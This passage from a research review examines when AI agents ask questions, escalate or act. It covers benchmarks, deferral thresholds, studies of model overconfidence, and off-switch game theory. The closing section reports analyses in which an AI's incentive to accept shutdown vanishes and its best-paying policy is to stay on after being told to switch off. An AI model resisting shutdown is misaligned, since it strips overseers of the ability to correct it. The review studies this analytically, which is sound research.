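*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Judging how sensitive an action is to these assumptions is close to estimating the value of information, but "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide when that value is high enough to justify a question.

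In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. It also trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous, according to its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

That study looked at about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped of its own accord, it did so for these reasons, among others:

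| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| Get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% are clearly clarifying questions about what the user wants. Offering a choice between approaches falls between a clarifying question and a full handover if Claude then carries out whichever one the user picks. Requests for passwords and test results are about access and facts, not preferences.

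In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found much less asking. They collected almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is the work it does between two user messages. Users interrupted it more often, in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns depending on how much of the code it wrote, whereas Anthropic reports more questions than interruptions.

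Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising but do not explain it. The two studies cover different months and different people, and Anthropic had Claude itself classify the sessions in its study. The disagreement may therefore come from the samples or from what each study counted as a question.

Developers also objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. Baumann and colleagues suggest that users are supervising the agent themselves to make up for how little it asks. But many of the objections would have come even if the agent had asked more, because questions don't prevent bugs and some people discover what they want only when they see a version they dislike. Anthropic cautions about its own figures that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Checking this requires a setting in which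 someone knows how useful each answer was, because a count of questions doesn't measure that.

### Ask2Decide: planning with facts only a person knows

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built such a setting in *From Questions to Decisions*. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, including routing vans, rostering nurses and assigning crews. The agent gets a short request and the organisation's records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has a few facts that the records lack, such as an unwritten rule, a road closed this morning or an order that has just come in. The agent can question the operator, run an optimisation program called a solver, and submit a plan. The researchers tell the agent that its first plan is the one that counts, although it may revise a rejected plan up to twice.

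The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about particular objects, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" The operator doesn't answer general questions like "Any other constraints?" because the answer would reveal every hidden fact at once.

Since the tasks are optimisation problems, a solver can calculate how much each hidden fact matters. It first gives every plan x a loss ℓ(x; θ), where θ is the problem as it really stands. The loss is 1 if the plan cannot be carried out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a hidden fact h is then its regret:

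Δₕ(S) = minₓ max { ℓ(x; θ_S), ℓ(x; θ_S∪{h}) }

Here S is the set of other hidden facts that the agent already knows. The agent doesn't know whether h holds, so it has to commit to one plan without knowing which of two problems it faces. The regret is the larger of the plan's two losses, one for each problem, when the plan is chosen to make that larger loss as small as possible.

In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records have vehicle 1 returning by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. Suppose the shortest plan under the records covers 100 kilometres and misses the earlier deadline, while the shortest plan that meets it covers 135. The 100-kilometre plan has a loss of 0 if the deadline is 11:40 and 1 if it is 10:00. The 135-kilometre plan has losses of 0.35 and 0. The safest choice is therefore the longer route, and the regret is 0.35. (The distances are invented,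 but the solver's figure for this fact was 0.353.)

Unlike the value of information, which is an average, regret is based on the worst case. Calculating it requires no probabilities, which is convenient for a benchmark, but a far-fetched possibility counts as much as a likely one.

A fact can lower the best possible outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret is zero. The true price of maltose changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

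The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In the ride task, the regret for the 10:00 deadline falls to 0.007 once the agent has learned the other hidden facts. The regret for a limit of 25 minutes per ride rises, from 0 when the limit is considered alone to 0.141 when the agent knows the rest. An agent that values questions one at a time, as REVOIR does, would therefore assign no value to asking about the limit at the start.

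Many of the relevant facts have a twin, a fact of the same form about another object, which sounds as important but does not affect which plan is best. For example, vehicle 1's return deadline is relevant, while its twin, vehicle 2's deadline of 10:40, is not. Of the 235 hidden facts, 131 are relevant and 95 are twins. An agent that asks about everything would uncover both kinds equally often, but one that works out which facts could change its plan should uncover relevant facts more often than twins.

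Four models took the test with a simulated operator. They also planned each task once with every hidden fact in front of them.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 8.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| First plans impossible to carry out | 58% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
| Loss of first plan, facts hidden | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
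| Loss of plan, all facts given | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Relevant facts uncovered before first plan | 52% | 39% | 43% | 3% |
| Twins uncovered before first plan | 41% | 32% | 38% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts, 5 to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58 to 98% when they had to ask. GPT-6.1 Sol could solve nearly every problem when it had all the facts, so almost all of its loss came from facts it had not found out. The weaker models also had trouble with planning. On the 17 largest tasks for which the solver could prove which plan was best, DeepSeek's average loss was 0.59 even when it had all the facts.

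Leaving aside GLM, which barely asked, the models uncovered 39 to 52% of the relevant facts and 32 to 41% of the twins, a difference of 5 to 11 percentage points. Excluding facts that the operator mentioned without being asked gives much the same difference. Even this small preference for relevant facts is uncertain, because each model did each task once and the 95% intervals for GPT-6.1 Sol overlap, at 42 to 63% for relevant facts and 30 to 53% for twins. On the 17 large tasks, all three models uncovered twins slightly more often than relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and still uncovered only 37% of the relevant facts.

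Although the twins sound equally important, it is fair to expect better of the agents because they had a way to tell them apart. Before asking about vehicle 1, an agent could run the solver with an earlier deadline and see whether the plan changed, then do the same for vehicle 2. Value-of-information methods use this calculation. Tang, Fan and colleagues suggest building an agent that ranks its questions this way, but they have not tested one.

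A better objection is that a real dispatcher would answer "anything unusual today?", which the operator's rule prevents, so the benchmark probably produces a larger share of impossible plans than real work would. The rule does less to explain why models favoured relevant facts only weakly, since an open question would have revealed the twins too.

The uncertainty in Ask2Decide is mostly about facts. About 9% of the hidden items change the plan's goal, which is closer to a preference, and none raises a moral question. Someone who has not yet decided what matters more, such as a daughter torn between safety and independence, would be harder to question than a dispatcher who already has the answer written down.

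### What simulated users get wrong

In another part of the study, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. They were not dispatchers or nurses, so the researchers gave them notes containing the hidden facts, along with an automatic check of each plan. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the planning agent throughout. The researchers compared the participants with a default user simulator, a language model that received the notes and the rules in a single prompt.

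People wrote shorter replies. More importantly, after a wrong plan, they said or hinted that something was wrong without giving the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies. The default simulator left that fact out only 7% of the time.

This can change which strategy looks best. Suppose the care assistant is choosing among four arrangements. The most likely one has a probability of 0.4, and the others have 0.2 each. The right arrangement is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and any question or correction subtracts 1. If the assistant asks first and gets a truthful answer, the outcome is worth 9. It could instead show the family a draft booking for the most likely arrangement. If the draft is wrong and the family says what they want, the outcome is also worth 9. If they say only "not that one", the assistant has three equally likely options left and one more attempt, worth 10/3 −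 1, or about 2.3.

When 7% of objections are refusals with no explanation, showing the draft has an expected payoff of about 9.1 and narrowly beats asking first. At 43%, the expected payoff of showing the draft falls to about 7.7, and asking first is clearly better. A designer who had tested the assistant only on the default simulator would have picked the wrong strategy for users who often refuse without explaining. REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct it, but that saving may also shrink with people who explain less.

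The 43% figure may not apply to a family discussing their own father, because the participants were playing a role and had been told to answer only questions about particular objects. The default simulator had the same instructions, though, so the instructions do not explain the gap between the participants and the simulator.

Simulated users can bias results in either direction. DeepSeek's first plan was impossible to carry out in 33% of sessions with people and 48% with the default simulator, so the simulator made asking look harder than it was. The final plan was impossible to carry out in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% with the simulator, a small difference in the opposite direction. Results obtained with simulated users are least reliable when they depend on how users react to mistakes.

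The researchers used the human sessions to build a better simulator, CalOp, which played the operator in the main experiment. For each reply, CalOp first picks a type of behaviour at random, such as rejecting a plan with or without a reason, with probabilities that match how often people did each. One call to a language model then selects the facts to reveal, and another writes the reply. CalOp withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the human rate, and about 1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

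Using CalOp did not overturn the main finding. On 24 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan failed 16 times with CalOp and 14 times with the default simulator. When the operator supplied every fact at the start, the first plan failed once or twice.

Revisions also hide a model's failure to ask good questions. GLM asked almost nothing, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections, because each rejection was evidence that something was wrong. The other three models started with very different losses but all finished between 0.42 and 0.45. A benchmark that scores only the final result would therefore rate a model that asks good questions about the same as one that guesses and waits for complaints. The difference matters in the care case, where the complaint might come after the father had moved.

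*SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents question a simulated client before writing software, takes the opposite approach to CalOp. A second model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. This makes it easier to tell whether the agent asked well, but it also means the agent doesn't have to deal with a client who leaves things out.

### Training models to ask

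If raters judge one reply at a time, a question is at a disadvantage because it doesn't contain an answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) addressed this with a method that, as Tang, Tomov and colleagues describe it, simulates the later turns of a conversation and uses them to train a model when to clarify and when to answer. A question about safety and independence then gets credit for the booking it leads to. STaR-GATE (2024), an earlier method, also judged a question by the quality of the final reply it made possible. In both methods, the credit depends on how the simulated user replies, so a simulated user who always explains everything could teach a model that one question is enough.

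*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) produces training examples without human labels by looking for disagreement between models. The requests are everyday ones such as "Recommend some coffee shops", so the uncertainty is mostly about preferences and missing details.

1. Five different language models answer the same request. The program groups answers with similar meanings and calculates the entropy of the groups.
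2. If the entropy is at least 0.45, this counts as a sign that the request needs clarifying. Another model reads the request and judges separately whether something essential is missing. If the two signals conflict, a further model decides.
3. For a request that needs clarifying, a model writes three questions about different missing details, and a simulated user answers them.
4. The five models answer the request again with each reply added. The program keeps the question that reduced the entropy most.

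Under this threshold, any disagreement among the five answers counts as a sign of ambiguity, because a single dissenting answer gives an entropy of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). But models can also disagree because some of them lack a fact that the user may not know either. Step 2 includes a separate judgement partly for this reason.

Yang and colleagues trained CLAIM, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 of these examples, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs among several attempts. ClariLM, an earlier system, used about 120,000 examples. On three test sets, CLAIM was right about whether to ask 82%, 87% and 65% of the time, compared with 81%, 90% and 64% for ClariLM. CLAIM did about as well with a twelfth of the data, though both were only moderately better than chance on the hardest set.

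Choosing questions by information gain helped the model ask about the right missing detail. On one test set, a version trained by imitation alone did so 55% of the time with the information-gain step and 43% without it, although the model was almost as good at deciding whether to ask without that step. Reinforcement learning improved the decision about whether to ask on all three sets, but on one of them the share of questions about the right detail dropped from 72% to 63%.

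These scores measure agreement with reference labels. Yang and colleagues also asked people to compare the models' replies, and these people preferred CLAIM's replies to those of most other models. Neither test shows whether answers to the models' questions would have changed a decision, but Ask2Decide uses its twins to measure this. Selecting questions by information gain can also favour ones that would not change the decision, like the earlier question about the four care agencies. If all five models assume that an old man who has fallen belongs in a residential home, the entropy is zero, and only the separate judgement in step 2 could still flag that something is missing.

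## How systems decide to hand over a whole decision

Besides deciding whether to ask a clarifying question, an assistant needs a rule for when to hand over the whole decision to the person. Systems usually weigh the harm an error would cause against the time the person would have to spend.

### The threshold, and what it assumes about the person

Suppose the assistant favours the visiting carers, and p is the probability that the family would choose them too. Let c_w be the cost of a wrong choice and c_ℓ the cost of the time the family would spend deciding. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w and a handover costs c_ℓ, so the assistant should hand over when

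p < 1 − c_ℓ / c_w

This is Chow's rule for abstaining, except that the penalty for abstaining now represents somebody's time. If an error is four times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An assistant that is 60% sure should hand over, because acting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and a handover has a loss of 1. At 80%, the expected loss from acting is 0.8, so it should act. The threshold falls to 50% if errors are twice as bad as handovers and rises to 98% if they are fifty times as bad.

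DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold does as well when the assistant estimates p accurately, and that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost. An assistant that overestimates p by 15 percentage points acts whenever its real chance of being right is at least 60%. If that chance is 65%, acting has an expected cost of 1.4, compared with 1 for a handover, so the assistant should have handed over the decision.

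The formula assumes that the person is always right. Suppose instead that the person is right with probability q. A handover then costs c_ℓ + (1 − q)c_w, and the assistant should hand over when

p < q − c_ℓ / c_w

If the person errs 10% of the time and errors again count four times as much as handovers, the threshold drops from 75% to 0.90 − 0.25, or 65%. An assistant that is 70% sure should now act, because its expected loss is 1.2, compared with 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 for a handover. The correction matters even more when the stakes are high, because the uncorrected threshold approaches 100% as errors become more serious, while the corrected one never exceeds 90%. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same formula for a small language model that passes work to a stronger one.

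A study of kidney allocation suggests that 10% is a realistic figure for some decisions about values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, a method that *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had used on a smaller scale. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and 404 people completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20% of the time, more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. If the most common answer counts as the right one, the threshold in the example lies between 69% and 55%.

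But the most common answer may not be the right one. Some participants considered fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. A person who changes an answer after thinking harder has not made an error, and Keswani and colleagues leave open whether a system should follow the earlier view or the later one. Until someone settles that, q has no definite value for a moral choice. Models trained to predict the least stable participants also had error rates 5 to 16% higher than models of the stable ones, so p and q may fall together.

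### Training a router on two sets of mistakes

People's answers were least stable on the hard pairs, which are probably also the ones a system would want to hand over. A single figure for the person's reliability is therefore too crude, and learning to defer replaces it with an estimate for each case. Mozannar and Sontag count the mistakes of the whole system:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

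Here h(x) is the model's answer to case x, m is the expert's answer and y is the correct one. The router r(x) is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 otherwise. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true, so the total counts the model's mistakes only on cases the system keeps and the expert's only on cases it hands over. To minimise the total, the system should hand over whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Adding a cost for the expert's time gives the corrected threshold again, except that p and q now depend on the case.

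Minimising this count directly is computationally hard. Mozannar and Sontag instead treated "hand over" as one more answer the network can give. In each training example, the network is rewarded for the correct answer and, if the expert got that example right, also for handing over. With enough data, the score for handing over becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being right, on the same scale as the scores for the ordinary answers. The network then picks the option with the highest score. The method needs records of the expert's past decisions, but not the information behind them.

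A simpler method would train the model alone, estimate the expert's reliability separately and compare the two. That can waste the model's capacity. Suppose an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model is too simple to fit both. Trained alone, the model compromises and may fit neither group, when it should have learned the smaller one and left the rest to the expert. In 200 such simulations, joint training beat the separate method by 6.4 percentage points on average. In another test, the task was to sort photographs into ten classes, and a simulated expert knew five of them and guessed at the others. With 2,000 examples, joint training reached 70% accuracy and the separate method 62%. These tasks have correct answers, so the results are about questions of fact rather than values.

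Under this objective, a system may have to keep the decision it is less sure about and hand over the other. In the earlier examples of the agencies' staffing next winter and the father's feelings about his house, suppose an error carries a loss of 10 and a handover a loss of 1. If the assistant is 55% sure about the staffing and the family would do no better, the expected loss is 4.5 for acting and 5.5 for handing over. If it is 80% sure about the father's feelings but the family would be right 98% of the time, the expected loss is 2 for acting and 1.2 for handing over.

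In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for language model agents doing household tasks in a text simulation. They replayed each run up to a chosen moment and tried every option from there: carrying on, passing the task to an expert program, or quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, passing the task on was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time, because many of the tasks could no longer be completed. The risk score could not distinguish the cases to pass on from the cases to quit. Recalibrating a confidence score to match actual success rates almost perfectly also did not improve decisions, because it left the cases ranked in the same order.

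When the researchers trained the same kind of predictor on how well handovers turned out, instead of on whether the agent would fail, the average shortfall from the best available option fell from 0.51 to 0.09. They then ran a similar controller on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper. The controller handed over 35% of tasks and 45% succeeded, while a system triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% and only 37% succeeded. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer.

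Shaikh reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that better calibration matters more than a smarter router, because the basic model assumes the helper is equally reliable on every case. Only the system's own chance of success varies, so an accurate estimate of that chance is enough to decide when to hand over. In the household tasks, the helper's chance of success varied too. Families are surely more like the household tasks, since they know a great deal about the father and little about the staffing of care agencies.

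A system can learn where help is useful only from cases in which it gets help. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) therefore have their program occasionally request help even when its score indicates no need. They tested it with three models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household plans and mathematics. Compared with letting the model decide when to get help, a threshold on the model's confidence led to fewer requests on some tasks and more on others. A score that learned from experience led to fewer requests in all 12 combinations of task and model, and missed useful help about equally often. Much of this help was information that the agent then used to decide for itself, so these findings apply to clarifying questions too.

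### How eight language models choose between acting and escalating

These routers are separate programs. An agent without one has to decide by itself whether to escalate, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models do this. The models came from four families, with a smaller and a larger model from each. Their tasks used records of real human decisions:

- whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking
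- whether a lender approved a loan
- whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a person rated more highly

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, then gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers ran 250 cases per condition and fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. The model switches from mostly escalating to mostly acting at the accuracy where this line crosses 50%.

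| Model | Switches to acting at | Cost of an error, in handovers, that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

The last column follows from the threshold formula. For the bottom two models, the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so no cost of error would justify their behaviour. The prompts in this part of the study didn't specify costs, so none of the other thresholds was wrong. The models behaved as if errors mattered to very different degrees. Size did not predict how cautious a model was. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was far less cautious than the smaller one. All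 eight are well behind today's best models, so the figures are dated, but a designer who swaps one model for another could still unintentionally change how often people get to decide.

The researchers removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without the hint, and had escalated 30% with hints when its accuracy was 85%, they inferred that it was acting as if it were 85% accurate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated overall, with an estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but only because underestimates of up to 38 points on loans offset overestimates of up to 27 points on toxic comments.

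This indirect inference assumes that a model's escalation rate depends only on its estimate of its own accuracy, yet several models escalated more at some higher accuracies than at lower ones. The overconfidence is probably real, since it appeared across several models and tasks, but the individual self-estimates are rough.

The researchers then tried to move two of the models towards the 75% threshold by telling them that an error is four times as bad as escalating, letting them reason for longer, or both. The table shows how often each model made the choice the threshold requires.

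| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Without the stated costs, a model could not know that the target was 75%, so the low scores in those rows don't show poor judgement. Even when Qwen3.5-9B knew the costs, it barely improved if it could not reason about them. Reasoning alone did not help either. The model made better predictions but also escalated less.

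Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the penalty for an error, and compare the result with the penalty for handing over. The model then chose correctly in 98 to 100% of cases, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data. When they removed the hint, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75 and 85%. When the penalty for an error was four times that for a handover, where the exact accuracy matters most, it chose correctly only 48 to 68% of the time.

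So the training taught the model to apply the threshold but not to estimate its own accuracy. In the father's case, the assistant would have to estimate that accuracy itself, because no database shows how often its guesses about this family are correct.

### Moral dilemmas

The part of the study closest to value judgements is in an appendix. It uses the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should save when someone is bound to die. A case might involve choosing between two elderly pedestrians and three passengers. The models predicted the recorded choice and then decided whether to escalate. Content filters kept both GPT-5 models out of this part.

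| Model | Accuracy with hint | Escalated | Accuracy without hint | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 68% | 52% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70% | 93% | 69% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 84% | 65% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 98% | 71% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 97% | 40% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70% | 98% | 68% | 100% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret the high rates as appropriate uncertainty about questions that have no objectively correct answer. Low accuracy could also explain them. Every accuracy in the table is below 75%, so if an error is four times as bad as a handover, a system following the threshold would hand all these cases to a person, whatever they were about.

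The subject itself apparently makes models escalate, in addition to any effect of poor accuracy. On the other tasks, Qwen3.5-9B mostly acted once its accuracy passed 56%, but here it escalated 68% of cases at an accuracy of 61%. Without the hint, Mixtral's predictions fell below chance, yet it escalated slightly less. The models may escalate because of the moral disagreement or just out of caution about any scenario in which people die, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

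It is a limited test of value deferral because it scores models on predicting what a respondent chose. That is an empirical question, and a good strategy is to predict whatever most people choose in similar cases. If 65% of people would save the pedestrians, a model that always predicts this is right 65% of the time, and its other predictions count as errors only because those respondents disagree with the majority. A perfect score would show that the model can predict opinions, but not that it can determine who ought to be saved. Likewise, an assistant might correctly predict that most families lock the door when a relative starts to wander, but that would not establish whether this family wants to or whether doing so is permissible.

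The results show that these models will hand over moral decisions. Because no one received the escalated cases, the results don't show whether handing them over would have led to better decisions.

### What a single confidence number leaves out

The threshold compares acting with handing over and leaves out the option of asking one question. Suppose again that the penalty is 4 for an error and 1 for a handover, that it is 0.25 for a question, and that the family is always right. The assistant is 60% sure of its choice in two situations. In one, the choice depends only on whether independence matters more than safety, so one answer would settle it. In the other, the family has to weigh the father's moods, his attachment to the house and how much each of them can help, and one answer would only make the assistant 65% sure.

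| | Act | Ask, then act | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer settles it | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1 |
| It takes the family's whole judgement | 1.6 | 1.65 | 1 |

The assistant should ask when one answer would settle the matter and hand over the decision when it would not. Its confidence is 60% in both cases, so the 75% threshold makes it hand over in both. In the first case, the family then spends time on a decision that one short reply would have resolved. REVOIR can only ask or act, so it cannot hand over even when the choice takes the family's whole judgement. In that case it would rate asking as slightly worse than acting, and would therefore act.

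Handing over a decision can also be less accurate than asking a question. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnosis that depends on two yes-or-no clues, with a different diagnosis for each of the four combinations. The machine has one clue, from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor has the other, from the patient's history. Each is right half the time alone, and no rule for choosing between them does better. The machine is right every time if the doctor gives it the missing clue.

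In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model report two numbers at each step: its confidence that the next action is good, and how much the request leaves unspecified. The agent asks for clarification if the second number passes a set level. An agent choosing among many similar shirts may have low confidence even though the request is clear, and asking a question would not help it much.

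The test tasks were shopping and household chores, half of them with details deliberately removed, so the uncertainty was about what the user wanted done. Matsnev scored the agents with F1, which is higher when an agent asks about unclear requests and doesn't ask about clear ones. Averaged over five models, the two-number method scored 73% higher on the household tasks than a method that reported only confidence.

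Even so, a request can leave a lot unspecified that no single answer would resolve. "Arrange good care for my father" would probably get a high number whether the daughter has a settled priority or the family has yet to talk. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating the benefit of each possible intervention separately, which would allow a system to compare asking a question with handing over the decision, as in the table above. The language model experiments in this section do not test that choice, because Matsnev's agents could only ask or act, and those of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could only escalate or act.

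## How the split of knowledge between person and system settles the choice

An assistant that asks a question learns some of what the person knows and then makes the decision itself, while one that hands over with a report tells the person some of what it knows and leaves the decision to them. Which works better depends on what each side knows and how easily each can tell the other. Researchers have studied this with small assistance games in which the two sides have different information. Their results come from proofs and calculations, not from observing people use assistants.

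### Act, propose or switch off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let a person switch it off. In the game, the machine is considering one action and can carry it out at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the machine off. The shared payoff is U if the action happens and 0 if it does not. The person knows U but cannot write it down for the machine, which has only probabilities for U's possible values.

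Suppose the action is reserving the room in the residential home. Compared with leaving things as they are, the reservation is worth 4 if it suits the family and −6 if it doesn't, and the assistant is 70% sure that it does. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, and dropping the idea has a value of 0. If the assistant proposes the reservation and waits, the family approves it if it suits them and refuses it if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.

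Waiting is never the worse choice if the delay itself does no harm and the person is rational, meaning that they approve the action when U is above 0 and refuse it when U is below 0.

1. If the machine acts, the payoff is U, good or bad.
2. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0.
3. If it waits, the person picks the better of these outcomes, so the payoff is the larger of U and 0.
4. The larger of two numbers is never less than either of them. Waiting therefore does at least as well as acting or switching off for every value of U, and so it also does at least as well on average.

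Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks that U could be positive but could also be negative. The improvement over the best choice without waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The value added by waiting is the smaller of the expected gain from the cases where the action is good and the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. In the example, the expected gain is 2.8 and the expected loss is 1.8, so waiting adds 1.8. Without waiting, the assistant would have made the reservation, so the family benefits by avoiding the cases where that would be a mistake.

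The incentive to wait is therefore the value of learning whether the action is good, which is never negative for an ideal chooser. This incentive exists only because the person's response depends on U. If lightning switched the machine off half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.5, compared with 1 for acting.

### How certainty and human error weaken the incentive

A machine that is nearly certain has little to learn from waiting, and a person who makes mistakes teaches it less. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of waiting for any set of beliefs and any rate of human error. Let G be the expected gain from good cases, L the expected loss from bad ones, and q the probability that the person responds correctly. If q is the same for good and bad actions, their result becomes

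value of waiting = qG − (1 − q)L

The person lets through a share q of the gains G and, by mistake, a share 1 − q of the losses L. Acting at once is worth G − L. The table applies this to the reservation.

| Assistant's confidence that the room suits the family | Best result without waiting | Wait, family always right | Wait, family right 90% of the time | Wait, family right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
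| 50% | 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.34 | 1.42 |
| 95% | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.39 | 2.57 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 2.80 |

Waiting for approval is the better choice only if q, the chance that the family judges correctly, exceeds the larger of G and L divided by their sum, where G and L are the expected gain and expected loss from reserving the room. That threshold is 61% when the assistant is 70% sure and 93% when it is 95% sure. So if the assistant is 95% sure and the family errs one time in ten, it does better to reserve the room without approval. An assistant that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a family that is always right, and does worse by waiting for one that sometimes errs.

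Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't tell good driving from bad, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Their own model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person approves an action with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier person. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 0.5 about 62% of the time and an action worth 5 more than 99% of the time. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

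Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's responses follow U. The second term is what the machine would lose if the person overruled it at random.

A designer might try to keep a machine deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the payoff, especially when the machine has many actions to choose from. The machine's incentive to defer also depends on its having a sound model of what the person might want. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the incentive can vanish when that model is wrong.

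### A veto is less than a full handover

Proposing and waiting lies between a clarifying question and a full handover. The person's response in this game is binding, as in a handover, but the machine makes the only proposal and gets back a single yes or no, as it might from a clarifying question. The family can refuse the residential home, but refusing does not let them choose the son's house instead. If living with the son were worth 8, a full handover could achieve 8, while waiting for approval of the residential home could achieve at most 4.

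Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, show that a bare yes or no causes more trouble when the game continues. In their example, the machine has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to switch off. The machine now knows that this proposal was bad, but if it obeys, it gives up 99 rounds in which it could propose the good action. The policy with the highest payoff is therefore to stay on.

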